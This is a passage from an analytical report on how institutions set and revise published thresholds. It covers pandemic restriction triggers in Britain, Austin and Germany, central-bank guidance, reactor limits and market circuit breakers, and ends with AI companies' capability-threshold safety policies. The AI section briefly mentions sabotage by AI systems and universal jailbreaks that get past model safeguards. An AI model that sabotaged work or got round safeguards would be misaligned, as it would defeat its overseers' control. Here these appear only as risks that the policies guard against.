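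A government that misjudged R0 would still have protected its hospitals under this policy, but it would have been badly wrong about how long restrictions would last. With a trigger of 200, the peak stayed between 1,900 and 3,400 beds for every R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, while the share of time under restrictions ranged from 57 to 83 percent.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that Britain had to act before ICU admissions exceeded 200 a week. With 10-day stays, 5,000 beds can take 3,500 new patients a week, so the trigger was about 6 percent of that capacity. The simple formula gives a similar figure, 5 percent, for a doubling time of 5 days and a delay of 21 days.

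A good trigger can't make up for a weak action, though. When the researchers simulated leaving schools and universities open, peak demand at an R0 of 2.4 was about 10,000 beds at every trigger they tried, twice as many as Britain had. A national trigger can also miss a local outbreak. In one simulation from *Modelling COVID-19 contagion*, two short national lockdowns, 19 days in all, controlled the epidemic across England but left an outbreak in Leicester.

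### How Austin chose its numbers

In spring 2020, Austin's leaders agreed on the goals of preventing surges that would overwhelm hospitals and keeping costly restrictions as short as possible. Yang and colleagues turned these goals into an optimisation problem. Their model had four alert stages, each of which cut transmission by a fixed proportion, from 51 percent in the mildest (blue) to 78 percent in the strictest (red). They estimated these proportions from the area's hospital data for February to October 2020. They assigned a cost of 1 to each day in the blue stage, 10 in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red.

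A computer then searched for the admission thresholds with the lowest average cost over 300 simulated epidemics. At least 95 percent of the epidemics had to stay within the 331 ICU beds hospitals expected to have for COVID-19 patients. The resulting rule was to enter the yellow, orange and red stages when the seven-day average of daily admissions passed 10, 20 and 120 respectively, and to stay in each stage for at least two weeks.

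The researchers compared this rule with four others in 300 new simulations.

| Rule | Red stage begins above | Median days in red, October 2020 to September 2021 | Chance of running out of ICU beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7 percent |
| Two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7 percent |
| Four stages, protecting all hospital beds instead of ICU beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20 percent |
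| Based on France's rule | 60 percent of ICU beds | 39 | 38 percent |
| Based on a Harvard institute's proposal | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0 percent |

The French-style rule did worse than Austin's on both counts. It didn't trigger the red stage until beds had filled, so the stage started late and had to last longer. The Harvard-style rule was safe but imposed three times as many days in red. The comparison favors Austin's rule, because the researchers had tuned it to the same model they used to score all five. French officials and the Harvard institute hadn't designed their rules for Austin.

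The thresholds also depend on two things that nobody could measure, which are how bad each stage is, with a red day counted as 100 times as bad as a yellow one, and how people will behave. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, which describes an earlier two-stage version, acknowledges that nobody can predict when transmission will rebound or by how much, although the optimal triggers assume a fixed rebound. Its sensitivity tests suggested that the triggers would still work despite errors about transmission in general, but not if the shielding of vulnerable people were relaxed.

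### Three waves in Austin

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues recalculated the thresholds and found that the city should enter the orange and red stages sooner. The city moved to red on 23 December. The number of ICU patients peaked at just under 200 on 12 January 2021.

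By March 2021, Travis County, which contains Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. That winter, the Austin area spent fewer days under state-ordered limits on restaurants, shops and elective surgery than any of the state's other 21 hospital regions. These results are encouraging, but the regions differ in age, income and much else, and some of the paper's authors helped to design or run the system.

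The Delta wave went worse. By then the city had five stages, and Stage 5 began at an average of 50 admissions a day. When the average reached 50 on 30 July 2021, Austin Public Health (2021) announced that the surrounding 11 counties had 16 staffed ICU beds left for 2.3 million people. By 9 August two were left, according to the Austin Chronicle's *ICU bed availability drops to all-time low*. Admissions rose by another two-thirds before they peaked on 11 August. Community Impact's *Austin ICUs remain crowded with COVID-19 patients, delaying some critical care* (2021) reported that on 17 September the area's ICUs held 223 COVID-19 patients and had staff for 200. Average admissions had by then fallen to 52, almost low enough for the city to relax to Stage 4. Admissions had given early warning as the wave grew, but they fell well before the ICUs emptied.

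Delta explains part of this failure. The Austin modellers estimated that it spread 65 percent more easily than earlier variants, made people with symptoms 80 percent more likely to be admitted to hospital, and kept patients in intensive care longer. The action tied to the threshold had also weakened. In December 2020 the city entered a stage that the model treated as a shelter-in-place order, but by summer 2021 officials were mainly urging people to get vaccinated and wear masks.

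*Projections for Variants of Concern under Austin's COVID-19 Staged-Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, October 2021) tested the thresholds again and found a weakness in the rule for relaxing to Stage 1 once average admissions fell below 5. Only 11 of 300 simulated epidemics got that low, but all 11 then had a rapid surge. A month later, with updated assumptions, *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021) found that 21 percent of simulations relaxed to Stage 1, again with a surge each time. It proposed also requiring weekly confirmed cases to fall below 5 per 100,000. The Austin researchers had earlier rejected case counts as a trigger for tightening, but hospitals and clinics seemed to detect a larger share of infections just after a surge, which made the counts more useful for deciding when to relax.

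When the Omicron variant arrived, the city lowered the Stage 4 threshold from 30 to 25 admissions a day in December 2021 because a forecast showed that admissions could reach record levels, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin health officials update city's staging thresholds for Risk-Based Guidelines*. It had also begun to publish thresholds for case rates alongside those for admissions. Just before Christmas, KVUE reported, case rates and test results were at Stage 5 levels while admissions, at 16 a day, were still in Stage 3. By 28 December admissions had reached 36. The city declared Stage 5 on 6 January 2022, two days after all three indicators had reached it, according to CultureMap Austin's *COVID update*. Case rates gave the earlier warning this time, and waiting for admissions to reach Stage 5 levels delayed the declaration by about two weeks.

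### Germany's incidence thresholds

Germany's main indicator was the seven-day incidence, the number of new confirmed infections per 100,000 people in a week. When the states began to lift their first restrictions in May 2020, they agreed that any district above 50 should take measures to control the virus. Officials justified the figure by the number of cases whose contacts local health offices could trace. In November 2020 a national law added a lower threshold of 35, above which districts were to take broad measures early enough to stay below 50.

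In March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake" at 100. According to The Local's *Is Hamburg proof that an 'emergency brake' can get Covid-19 cases down?*, many states then departed from the rule, although Hamburg mostly followed it. Parliament responded in April by writing the brake into federal law. The German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021) describes how it worked.

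| Seven-day incidence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Above 100 on three consecutive days | Two days later, restaurants, hotels and most leisure facilities closed, a household could meet only one other person, and a curfew ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. |
| Up to 150 | Shops selling non-essential goods could still serve customers by appointment with a negative test |
| Above 165 | Schools and nurseries stopped in-person classes and regular care, with some exceptions |

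No local official had to decide anything, and the built-in delay was short. If cases doubled every two weeks, a district's incidence would rise by about 28 percent in five days. Because infections are recorded before hospital admissions, using incidence also offset some of that delay.

*Diverse rise of infection dynamics throughout Germany* associates the brake with a continuing fall in new cases. Some states had already imposed the same contact limits, which gave the researchers a comparison. But vaccination was speeding up and the weather was getting warmer, so the fall can't all be credited to the law.

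The health minister, Jens Spahn, defended the law by pointing to intensive-care capacity, which he called "the hardest currency in this pandemic", but the law's trigger was a count of infections. That was reasonable in April 2021, when a given number of infections still led to a fairly predictable number of ICU patients. By September, vaccination had changed that relationship, and Germany made hospital admissions its main indicator.

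### How vaccines and variants changed the meaning of a case

A government that sets a case threshold for restrictions assumes that a certain share of cases will need a hospital bed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before vaccination 1 in 25 people who test positive go to hospital, and afterwards 1 in 100 do. Fifty cases per 100,000 people then lead to two admissions before vaccination, but it takes 200 cases to reach two admissions afterwards. If the government keeps its threshold at 50, it imposes the same restrictions when cases lead to a quarter as many admissions.

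Variants could raise or lower the share of infections that led to hospital admission. Delta made the average case in an unvaccinated person more dangerous. That share also depended on who was catching the virus. In the Austin area in late July and early August 2021, unvaccinated people made up 81 percent of COVID-19 admissions, although 64 percent of eligible people in Travis County were fully vaccinated.

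Omicron made even the hospital indicators less reliable. Figures in *One year of SARS-CoV-2 circulation in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region* show that French hospitals held an average of 3,474 COVID-19 patients during the Delta wave and 15,761 during the Omicron wave. About 23 percent of them were in intensive care under Delta, and 13 percent under Omicron. There were about 4.5 times as many hospital patients under Omicron as under Delta, but only about 2.6 times as many ICU patients. A threshold for hospital patients that a government had set under Delta to protect its ICUs would have been nearly twice as strict as necessary under Omicron.

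### The CDC's change of scale

Until February 2022, the CDC rated community transmission in each American county as low, moderate, substantial or high. Moderate began at 10 new cases per 100,000 people a week, substantial at 50 and high at 100, and the share of positive tests could also raise a county's level. The CDC recommended masks in indoor public places in counties with substantial or high transmission. During Omicron, Austin's rate reached 405, four times the cut-off for high transmission.

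On 25 February 2022 the CDC introduced community levels, based mainly on strain on hospitals. According to the CDC, users first checked whether an area had at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people in the past week. That determined which of two scales applied to new COVID-19 admissions and to the share of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. The worse of the two results set the level at low, medium or high. HHS's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) explains that the CDC counted all patients with COVID-19, whatever they had come to hospital for, because they all take up staff and beds.

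Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director, said the aim was to give people a break from masks when levels were low and to let them "reach for them again" if things got worse. The new measure tracked the harm much more directly, but it reacted later. Infections in a county could climb for a week or two before admissions raised its level, and masks put on only then would do little to prevent the admissions already on their way. The Federal Reserve accepted a similar delay in 2020 when it chose to wait for realised inflation.

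Health-care providers still had to use the old community transmission levels, as Home Health Line told its readers. A county with 150 cases per 100,000 and few COVID-19 patients in hospital therefore had high transmission and a low community level on the same day, so a nurse there might wear a mask at work but not in a shop.

### Arguments for and against these rules

Supporters of such rules argue that they shorten closures, and in Austin's simulations the four-stage rule did need far fewer days in the red stage than the other rules that protected ICUs. But in Report 9's simulations, even a well-chosen trigger left Britain under restrictions for most of two years. *COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management* argues that on-off policies give a false sense of relief. In its simulations, cases overshot the threshold by a wide margin and the periods of relaxation were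 too short to help the economy much. Since governments can hardly switch restrictions every few weeks, it recommends a low threshold and a quick response to any rise. Report 9's results also favoured low triggers, which saved many lives for a few extra weeks of restrictions.

The second benefit is predictability. People in a German district could look up the incidence and know whether shops would be open the following week. In Austin, the published thresholds let residents anticipate a change of stage, but officials had more discretion than the thresholds implied. Community Impact's *Austin health authorities outline COVID-19 surge risks* (2021) reported that when admissions first fell into the Stage 2 range in October 2021, officials waited to see whether the trend would last. That was sensible, since the average was hovering around the threshold.

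Authorities could plausibly manipulate a trigger, though the German states that evaded the emergency brake did so openly, by not applying it. An authority that wanted to avoid restrictions could test fewer people, which would lower the recorded incidence. Hospital admissions are harder to manipulate because sick people go to hospital however little testing is done. The estimate of hospital capacity is easier to change, and a fall of 131 beds was enough to change Austin's thresholds.

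Austin's handling of that change shows how awkward it is to revise a public number. The city feared that a sudden change would undermine public trust, so it didn't announce the lower thresholds when the researchers recommended them. It waited until admissions began to rise, but left enough time to win support before they reached the new levels. The delay did no apparent harm. Until the announcement, though, the city was publishing thresholds that its own advisers considered too high, and residents who relied on them would have expected the strictest measures later than the city planned to impose them.

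## Revising a threshold: what the cases share and where they relied on forecasts

Like Austin, central banks, stock exchanges, regulators and WHO have had to revise published thresholds, often after a prediction behind the threshold proved wrong. Some wrong predictions did much more damage than others, depending on which part of the commitment they supported.

### Which parts needed a prediction

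When the Federal Reserve adopted its 6.5 percent unemployment threshold, Bernanke gave reporters one prediction about timing and another about the effects of policy. According to *Fed ties rates to joblessness* (2012), he expected the economy to reach the committee's goals no sooner than mid-2015. He also said the committee had chosen 6.5 percent because its analyses suggested that full stimulus below that level could raise inflation.

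Unemployment crossed the threshold more than a year earlier than forecast, which did little harm because the promise didn't depend on the date. The claim about inflation mattered more because it determined where the threshold was set. The committee kept its rate near zero until unemployment was 5.0 percent, and inflation stayed below its goal, so it could probably have promised more in 2012. This evidence is imperfect because the committee also wound down its bond purchases over the same period.

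The table shows what someone had to predict to settle each part of nine commitments. "Arrival" means when or how fast a quantity would move, including its speed through the margin. "Consequences" means what a given value signified or would lead to. "Neither" includes parts that the drafters left blank. The action column describes the day the threshold was crossed, and the other columns mostly describe the drafting.

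| Threshold | Quantity measured | Level | Action | Time allowed | Revising or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 2012 | Both | Both | Consequences | Neither | Neither |
| Bank of England, 2013 | Consequences | Both | Consequences | Neither | Both |
| Federal Reserve, 2020 | Both | Consequences | Consequences | Neither | Consequences |
| Reactor pressure trip | Neither | Both | Neither | Neither | Consequences |
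| Reactor operating limits | Consequences | Both | Neither | Consequences | Consequences |
| American circuit breakers | Consequences | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| WHO phases, 2009 | Consequences | Consequences | Consequences | Neither | Neither |
| Austin admissions | Consequences | Both | Neither | Neither | Both |
| German incidence | Consequences | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |

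No entry in the action column includes a forecast of when the threshold would be crossed. Once it is crossed, officials read a value and no longer need to predict the date. This supports the main argument for thresholds. The exception is a condition on projected inflation, such as the Federal Reserve's in 2012 or the Bank of England's knockout, which would have made the committee act on a forecast.

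Some officials still had to predict consequences when they made their decisions. Reaching a central bank's threshold only led its committee to consider acting, so members had to judge what inflation would do if the committee waited. Governments with vaccine contracts had to guess how many doses they would need. In the other five cases, the rule specified what people or machines should do once they had the reading, although Austin's officials sometimes also judged whether a trend would last.

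The level column has the most predictions. Seven of the nine levels depended on an assumption about speed, usually because the drafters had left a margin. The exceptions, the Federal Reserve's 2020 promise and WHO's phases, had no margin for slow action. The Federal Reserve and WHO avoided forecasting speed by accepting a late start in raising interest rates and in making vaccine, respectively.

Eight of the nine also used a stand-in variable for at least some of their limits. A stand-in depends on a model of consequences, such as the assumption that unemployment reflects spare capacity or that a steady share of infections leads to hospital admission. Reactor pressure is the exception, since the pressure itself could break the pipes. The time column is nearly empty because most drafters either set no deadline or required action at once.

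### The case with the least forecasting

Of these cases, circuit breakers relied least on forecasts. The exchanges agreed on a trigger of a 7 percent fall without predicting the next crash, and the rule worked as designed in March 2020, during a pandemic its drafters had not foreseen.

Disagreement about how fast the index could fall hardly matters here. At the pace of the Flash Crash, about 9 percent in 13 minutes, the index would fall roughly 0.012 percent between one second's reading and the next, so the margin would be about a hundredth of a percentage point. A crash ten times as fast would need a margin of about a tenth of a point. In the hospital example, by contrast, where the delay was 14 days, halving the doubling time from 14 days to 7 lowered the trigger from 50 to 25 percent of capacity.

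Trading halts are short and cause little disruption. The exchanges also promise only to pause trading, which they can do, and make no promise about where prices will settle. A city that promises to keep its ICUs from overflowing has to predict whether its restrictions will work.

The exchanges still rely on some prediction. They assume that a large fall means buyers may be disappearing and that such falls are rare, though they were no longer rare in South Korea in 2026. Traders also make forecasts, and the magnet effect would come from their expecting a closure.

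Few other commitments could have all of these features. Reactor trips are similarly fast, but a needless shutdown costs the operator much more than a 15-minute halt costs an exchange.

### Four causes of revision

Some thresholds changed because the measure they used no longer tracked what it stood for. Germany and the CDC moved towards hospital figures after vaccination and new variants changed the share of infected people who became seriously ill. The Federal Reserve had a milder version of this problem in 2014, when the labour market looked stronger judged by unemployment than by wages. At Davis-Besse, unidentified leakage had been a poor measure of slow corrosion from the start, and the NRC eventually added inspections.

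In other cases the measure was still a sound stand-in, but the scale had shifted, so the same number meant something else. As the Dow rose, the point drops that the American exchanges had set as thresholds became smaller percentage declines. The same happened in Austin when its hospitals had fewer ICU beds for COVID-19 patients. These shifts are the easiest to correct in advance, because drafters can write the threshold as a percentage or a share of capacity. The exchanges eventually switched to percentages, but Austin's researchers had to rerun their simulations because admissions don't translate directly into a share of beds.

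A better model of consequences can also justify a new threshold. Reactors needed stricter trip settings to account for instrument drift, and Dominion's revised analysis allowed a higher limit at Millstone. But a newer model isn't always better. The Federal Reserve's 2020 strategy relied on its newer view that low unemployment caused little inflation, shortly before inflation surged in 2021.

The remaining cause is that compliance became burdensome. Many German states ignored the emergency brake once incidence had passed 100. The NRC let Davis-Besse run past the inspection date partly to spare its owner the expense of an early shutdown. This cause is probably more common than it looks, because the party that wants relief has reason to give a different explanation. It can also combine with another cause, as at Millstone, where Dominion asked for a new limit because of a two-week shutdown and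 the NRC agreed because of the heat calculation.

### Telling correction from retreat

Four questions help to separate a correction from a retreat:

- Did the change come before or after the crossing?
- Did it loosen the commitment, by asking less of the party it binds, or tighten it?
- Who had to approve it?
- Were the reasons new evidence or cost?

The answers for ten revisions, in the same order:

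- Federal Reserve, March 2014: before; looser, since words replaced a number; the committee alone; new evidence.
- Bank of England, February 2014: as unemployment reached 7 percent; looser; the committee alone; new evidence.
- Federal Reserve strategy, August 2025: after; looser, since it dropped the plan to make up for low inflation; the committee alone; probably new evidence.
- Millstone 2, 2014: after; looser; the NRC; cost led to the request and new analysis supported it.
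- Davis-Besse, 2001: almost certainly after, though nobody had found the leak; looser; the NRC; mainly cost.
- American exchanges, 1998: after; looser; the SEC; new evidence, and the cost of needless halts.
- American exchanges, 2012: after a crash that crossed no threshold; tighter at the first level; the SEC; new evidence.
- WHO phases, 2013: after; looser; WHO, following an outside review; new evidence.
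- Austin, 2020: before; tighter; the city, on its researchers' advice; new evidence.
- Germany, September 2021: after; looser for any given number of infections; parliament; new evidence.

Eight of the ten revisions loosened the commitment, but only Davis-Besse looks like a clear retreat, so loosening alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Revising a threshold before it is crossed is reassuring when the crossing is still far off, but a maker who can see it coming has the same motive to revise as one who has just reached it. The Federal Reserve said in March 2014 that it was updating its guidance because unemployment was nearing 6.5 percent. The direction of that change is more reassuring than its timing, because the committee was under no pressure to raise rates and went on to wait longer than it had promised.

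An outside approver helps if it is willing to refuse. The NRC approved the changes at both Millstone and Davis-Besse, and only an investigation by its inspector general established how much cost had influenced the Davis-Besse decision. The most informative question is why a threshold was revised, but often nobody can answer it until there is an investigation like that one. A practical check is whether the same body also tightens its thresholds when the evidence warrants it. The NRC did so after Davis-Besse and the American exchanges did in 2012, which makes their other revisions easier to trust.

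### Promises that become unattractive later

Most of these revisions came from mistakes about the world. Economists have paid more attention to cases where the maker of a promise wants to break it even though nobody has made a mistake. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, which assumes that policymakers mean well, agree on their goals, and know exactly what their actions will do.

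One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living there is worth 30 to the owners, a flood would cause 150 of damage, and a levee costs taxpayers 100. Once the houses exist, the government does best to build the levee, since 100 is less than 150. Owners know this, so they build houses, and society ends up 70 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build the levee, owners would lose 120 by building houses, so they would stay away.

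The reason is that people act on what they expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott prove the point with a two-period model, which in words comes to:

total effect of the later policy = its effect on the day + (how expecting it changed earlier choices × what those changes were worth)

A policymaker who decides on the day ignores the bracketed part, because those choices are already in the past. Choosing the best action each time therefore gives a worse result than keeping to a good rule, unless expectations have no effect or the choices they change don't matter. Kydland and Prescott add that a plan's decisions can depend on what people observe, so the argument covers state-contingent commitments as well as fixed ones.

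Kydland and Prescott (1977) recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years.

The vaccine contracts fit this theory best. Governments promised to buy so that manufacturers would reserve capacity, and France and Germany cut their orders once the doses existed. Patents, Kydland and Prescott's other example, have the same structure. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but firms that expect this will invent less. Vaccine manufacturers that expect governments to renegotiate will presumably charge more for the next reservation or reserve less capacity.

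The theory also describes a central bank's promise to keep interest rates low, which the bank may want to break once the economy recovers. It may keep the promise to protect its reputation. *Credible Forward Guidance* cites earlier work by Nakata (2018), who found that concern for reputation often outweighs the temptation. The Federal Reserve's record after 2012 can't show whether this is right, because the committee was never tempted to break its promise.

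The Federal Reserve's experience in 2021 fits Kydland and Prescott's theory poorly. They worry about a central bank that breaks its promise and lets inflation rise, but the Federal Reserve kept its promise while inflation rose. The rule was mistaken, and so was the forecast that inflation would soon fall. Their main argument excludes both kinds of mistake by assuming that policymakers understand the economy, though they do say it would be safer not to attempt active stabilisation until economists have a tested theory of business cycles.

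A two-year delay would have worked badly for most of the thresholds. The change the Federal Reserve made in March 2014 would have taken effect in March 2016, after it had raised rates. Austin would have faced the Delta wave with thresholds designed for 331 ICU beds, unless officials had used the emergency exception. In the Federal Reserve's transcript of her March 2014 press conference, Yellen said the committee would not want to remove all uncertainty from its guidance, because policy has to suit conditions years later. This is nearly the opposite of Kydland and Prescott's view.

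Kydland and Prescott also distinguish a game against nature from a game against people who anticipate the next move. River levels, reactor pressure and viruses don't respond to a threshold, which removes part of the reason for rigid rules, but the people bound by the rules do respond. If reactor operators expect the NRC to grant extensions, they have less reason to inspect early. Nobody has shown that FirstEnergy reasoned this way at Davis-Besse, but the NRC's decision would have given other operators grounds to do so.

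### Escape clauses that cost something

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposes a compromise between a rule that nobody can leave, which does harm when conditions change drastically, and one that its maker can leave freely, which may not bind. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too little when output falls. The government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, though dismissal would also hurt the government itself. After an ordinary shock, that harm outweighs the benefit, so the banker carries on. After an extreme one, dismissal becomes a credible threat, so the banker gives way and supports the economy.

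Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, mention two real arrangements of this kind. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances".

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed rate but may devalue it under stress. He concluded that a loss to society as a whole can't produce the best rule, so the policymaker has to bear a private penalty for devaluing, such as a salary cut that goes to the government's budget.

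Obstfeld also showed that even the right penalty can fail, because people's expectations affect the pressure to leave. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Unless the government then devalues, employers hire fewer people, which makes devaluing more attractive. In a simplified version of his formula,

gain from leaving = (shock + devaluation that people already expect)²

Suppose the policymaker's penalty for leaving the fixed rate is 9. If nobody expects a devaluation, the policymaker leaves only after a shock larger than 3. If people expect a devaluation of 2, a shock larger than 1 is enough. The same penalty can therefore produce a firm promise or a weak one, depending on what people expect, and Obstfeld found that the weak one can be much worse than a fixed rate with no escape clause.

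Reactor licences come closest to Lohmann's design. To change a limit, the operator pays for an analysis, applies to the NRC and often keeps the plant within the old limit while it waits. These requirements did not restrict changes to extreme events, though. Since the mid-1980s operators have regularly asked for longer repair times, probably because they pay for an amendment once and benefit from it for the rest of the licence. Lohmann's government, by contrast, would incur a new loss each time it dismissed a banker. The NRC's one-time extensions are closer to her design, since an operator has to make a new case for each one.

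None of the Bank of England's three knockouts ended its promise, and the Federal Reserve never used its general exit in 2021. Neither central bank faced an explicit penalty for using its escape clauses, which by Lohmann's reasoning should have made them too easy to use. Leaving may have carried a hidden penalty in damage to the committee's reputation. A simpler explanation is that officials who expected inflation to fall didn't think the shock was extreme, and an escape clause with a penalty works only if its holder recognises the emergency.

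Mihov and Sibert object that no such clause can define in advance exactly which conditions justify leaving, so a government could call an ordinary downturn extreme. They also doubt that any government could choose both the central banker's preferences and the cost of an override as precisely as Lohmann's result requires.

Their alternative is a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. In their model, some members always vote for zero inflation, and others want to stimulate the economy. Newer members of the second kind have a reason to vote for zero inflation at first, because a reputation for toughness lowers expected inflation and makes a later stimulus more effective. That reputation is worth less to them when a shock is large, so the committee tends to keep inflation low in normal times and respond in a crisis, without a set definition of a crisis.

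## Capability thresholds at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first AI safety policy built on capability thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted as if their models had crossed some of these thresholds, usually without being sure they had. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In November it paused the release of new models, although its policy no longer required it to.

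### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally paired each capability threshold with an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards that grew stricter from ASL-2 to ASL-3 and beyond. Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to much less.

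OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones.

| Part | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity tested | Help with weapons of mass destruction; automation of AI research | Help with chemical and biological weapons; opportunity for sabotage by AI; automation of AI research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
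| Example of a level | Help people with basic technical training make such weapons | AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| Action | Put the required safeguards in place, or don't train or deploy | Maintain ASL-3 protections, pursue published goals, report on the risks | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
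| Time allowed | None; safeguards come first | 30 days to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model | None; safeguards come first |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and a trust if the case rests largely on competitors' risks | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Revising or leaving | Board approves changes; safeguards may drop if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Board approves changes; the promise to delay applies only in certain competitive situations | Requirements may change if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

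The trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company that helps choose its board.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under the framework, the company tests for "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them to leave time to prepare a response. In the February 2025 version, Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other companies did. Google initially promised less than the other two companies, so it has had less to retract.

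In all three cases, the company that makes the promise also tests the model, judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the rule.

### What each version changed

| Date | Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First thresholds, with a pause if safeguards fell behind | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | No release if risk after safeguards exceeded "medium"; no further development if it exceeded "high" | |
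| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | First critical capability levels | |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Six months between tests instead of three; no fixed buffer; self-replication no longer a trigger; broader competitor clause |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Recommended security for each level | Some safeguards depend on other companies |
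| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Clearer criteria for which abilities to track | Persuasion no longer tracked; new competitor clause |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | | Security standard excludes more insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Threshold for harmful manipulation | |
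| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports; public safety goals; some outside review | Pause commitment; undefined higher safety levels |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Doubling researchers' productivity clearly doesn't meet the AI research threshold |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Reworded threshold for novel weapons | |
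| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Must disclose each redaction in a public report | Steady AI progress doesn't meet the AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Since May 2025, most of the commitments Anthropic has added are duties to report or accept review, and most of those it has removed limited what it could train, release or leave unprotected.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its policy shows how missing a requirement can lead to loosening it. The company admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks, and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer in computing power that the policy required. The new version allowed six months between rounds of tests and dropped the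 fixed buffer.

The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic's explanation that frequent tests had crowded out better ones is plausible. The buffer, which was the policy's safety margin, was the more serious problem because Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large it needed to be. The company replaced it with informal estimates of how further training would affect a model's abilities.

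### The edit of May 2025

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from most thieves. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from this requirement were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time.

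Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that called for the standard. For biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them made little difference to the risk. For AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

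Critics on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that Anthropic had lowered the standard just before having to meet it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complained more generally that the company had changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's reasoning about theft also has a gap, because a single insider who published stolen weights could give many people a model without safeguards.

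Anthropic made this change just before it activated the standard. The change loosened the requirement and needed no outside approval. Anthropic's stated reason was about risk, not cost, but it could have worked that reason out long before May 2025, so the timing makes the critics' suspicion reasonable.

### Acting without knowing whether a model has crossed

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 alongside Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it had not concluded that the model could do so. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, tighter security, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections.

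Anthropic later wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model is neither clearly below a threshold nor clearly above it. The company could deal with its own uncertainty by adopting a threshold's safeguards early. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, and "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for action.

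Acting on a possibility works better for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones. A simple rule, which is not Anthropic's, shows why. A company should adopt a safeguard when

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of the safeguard ÷ harm it would prevent

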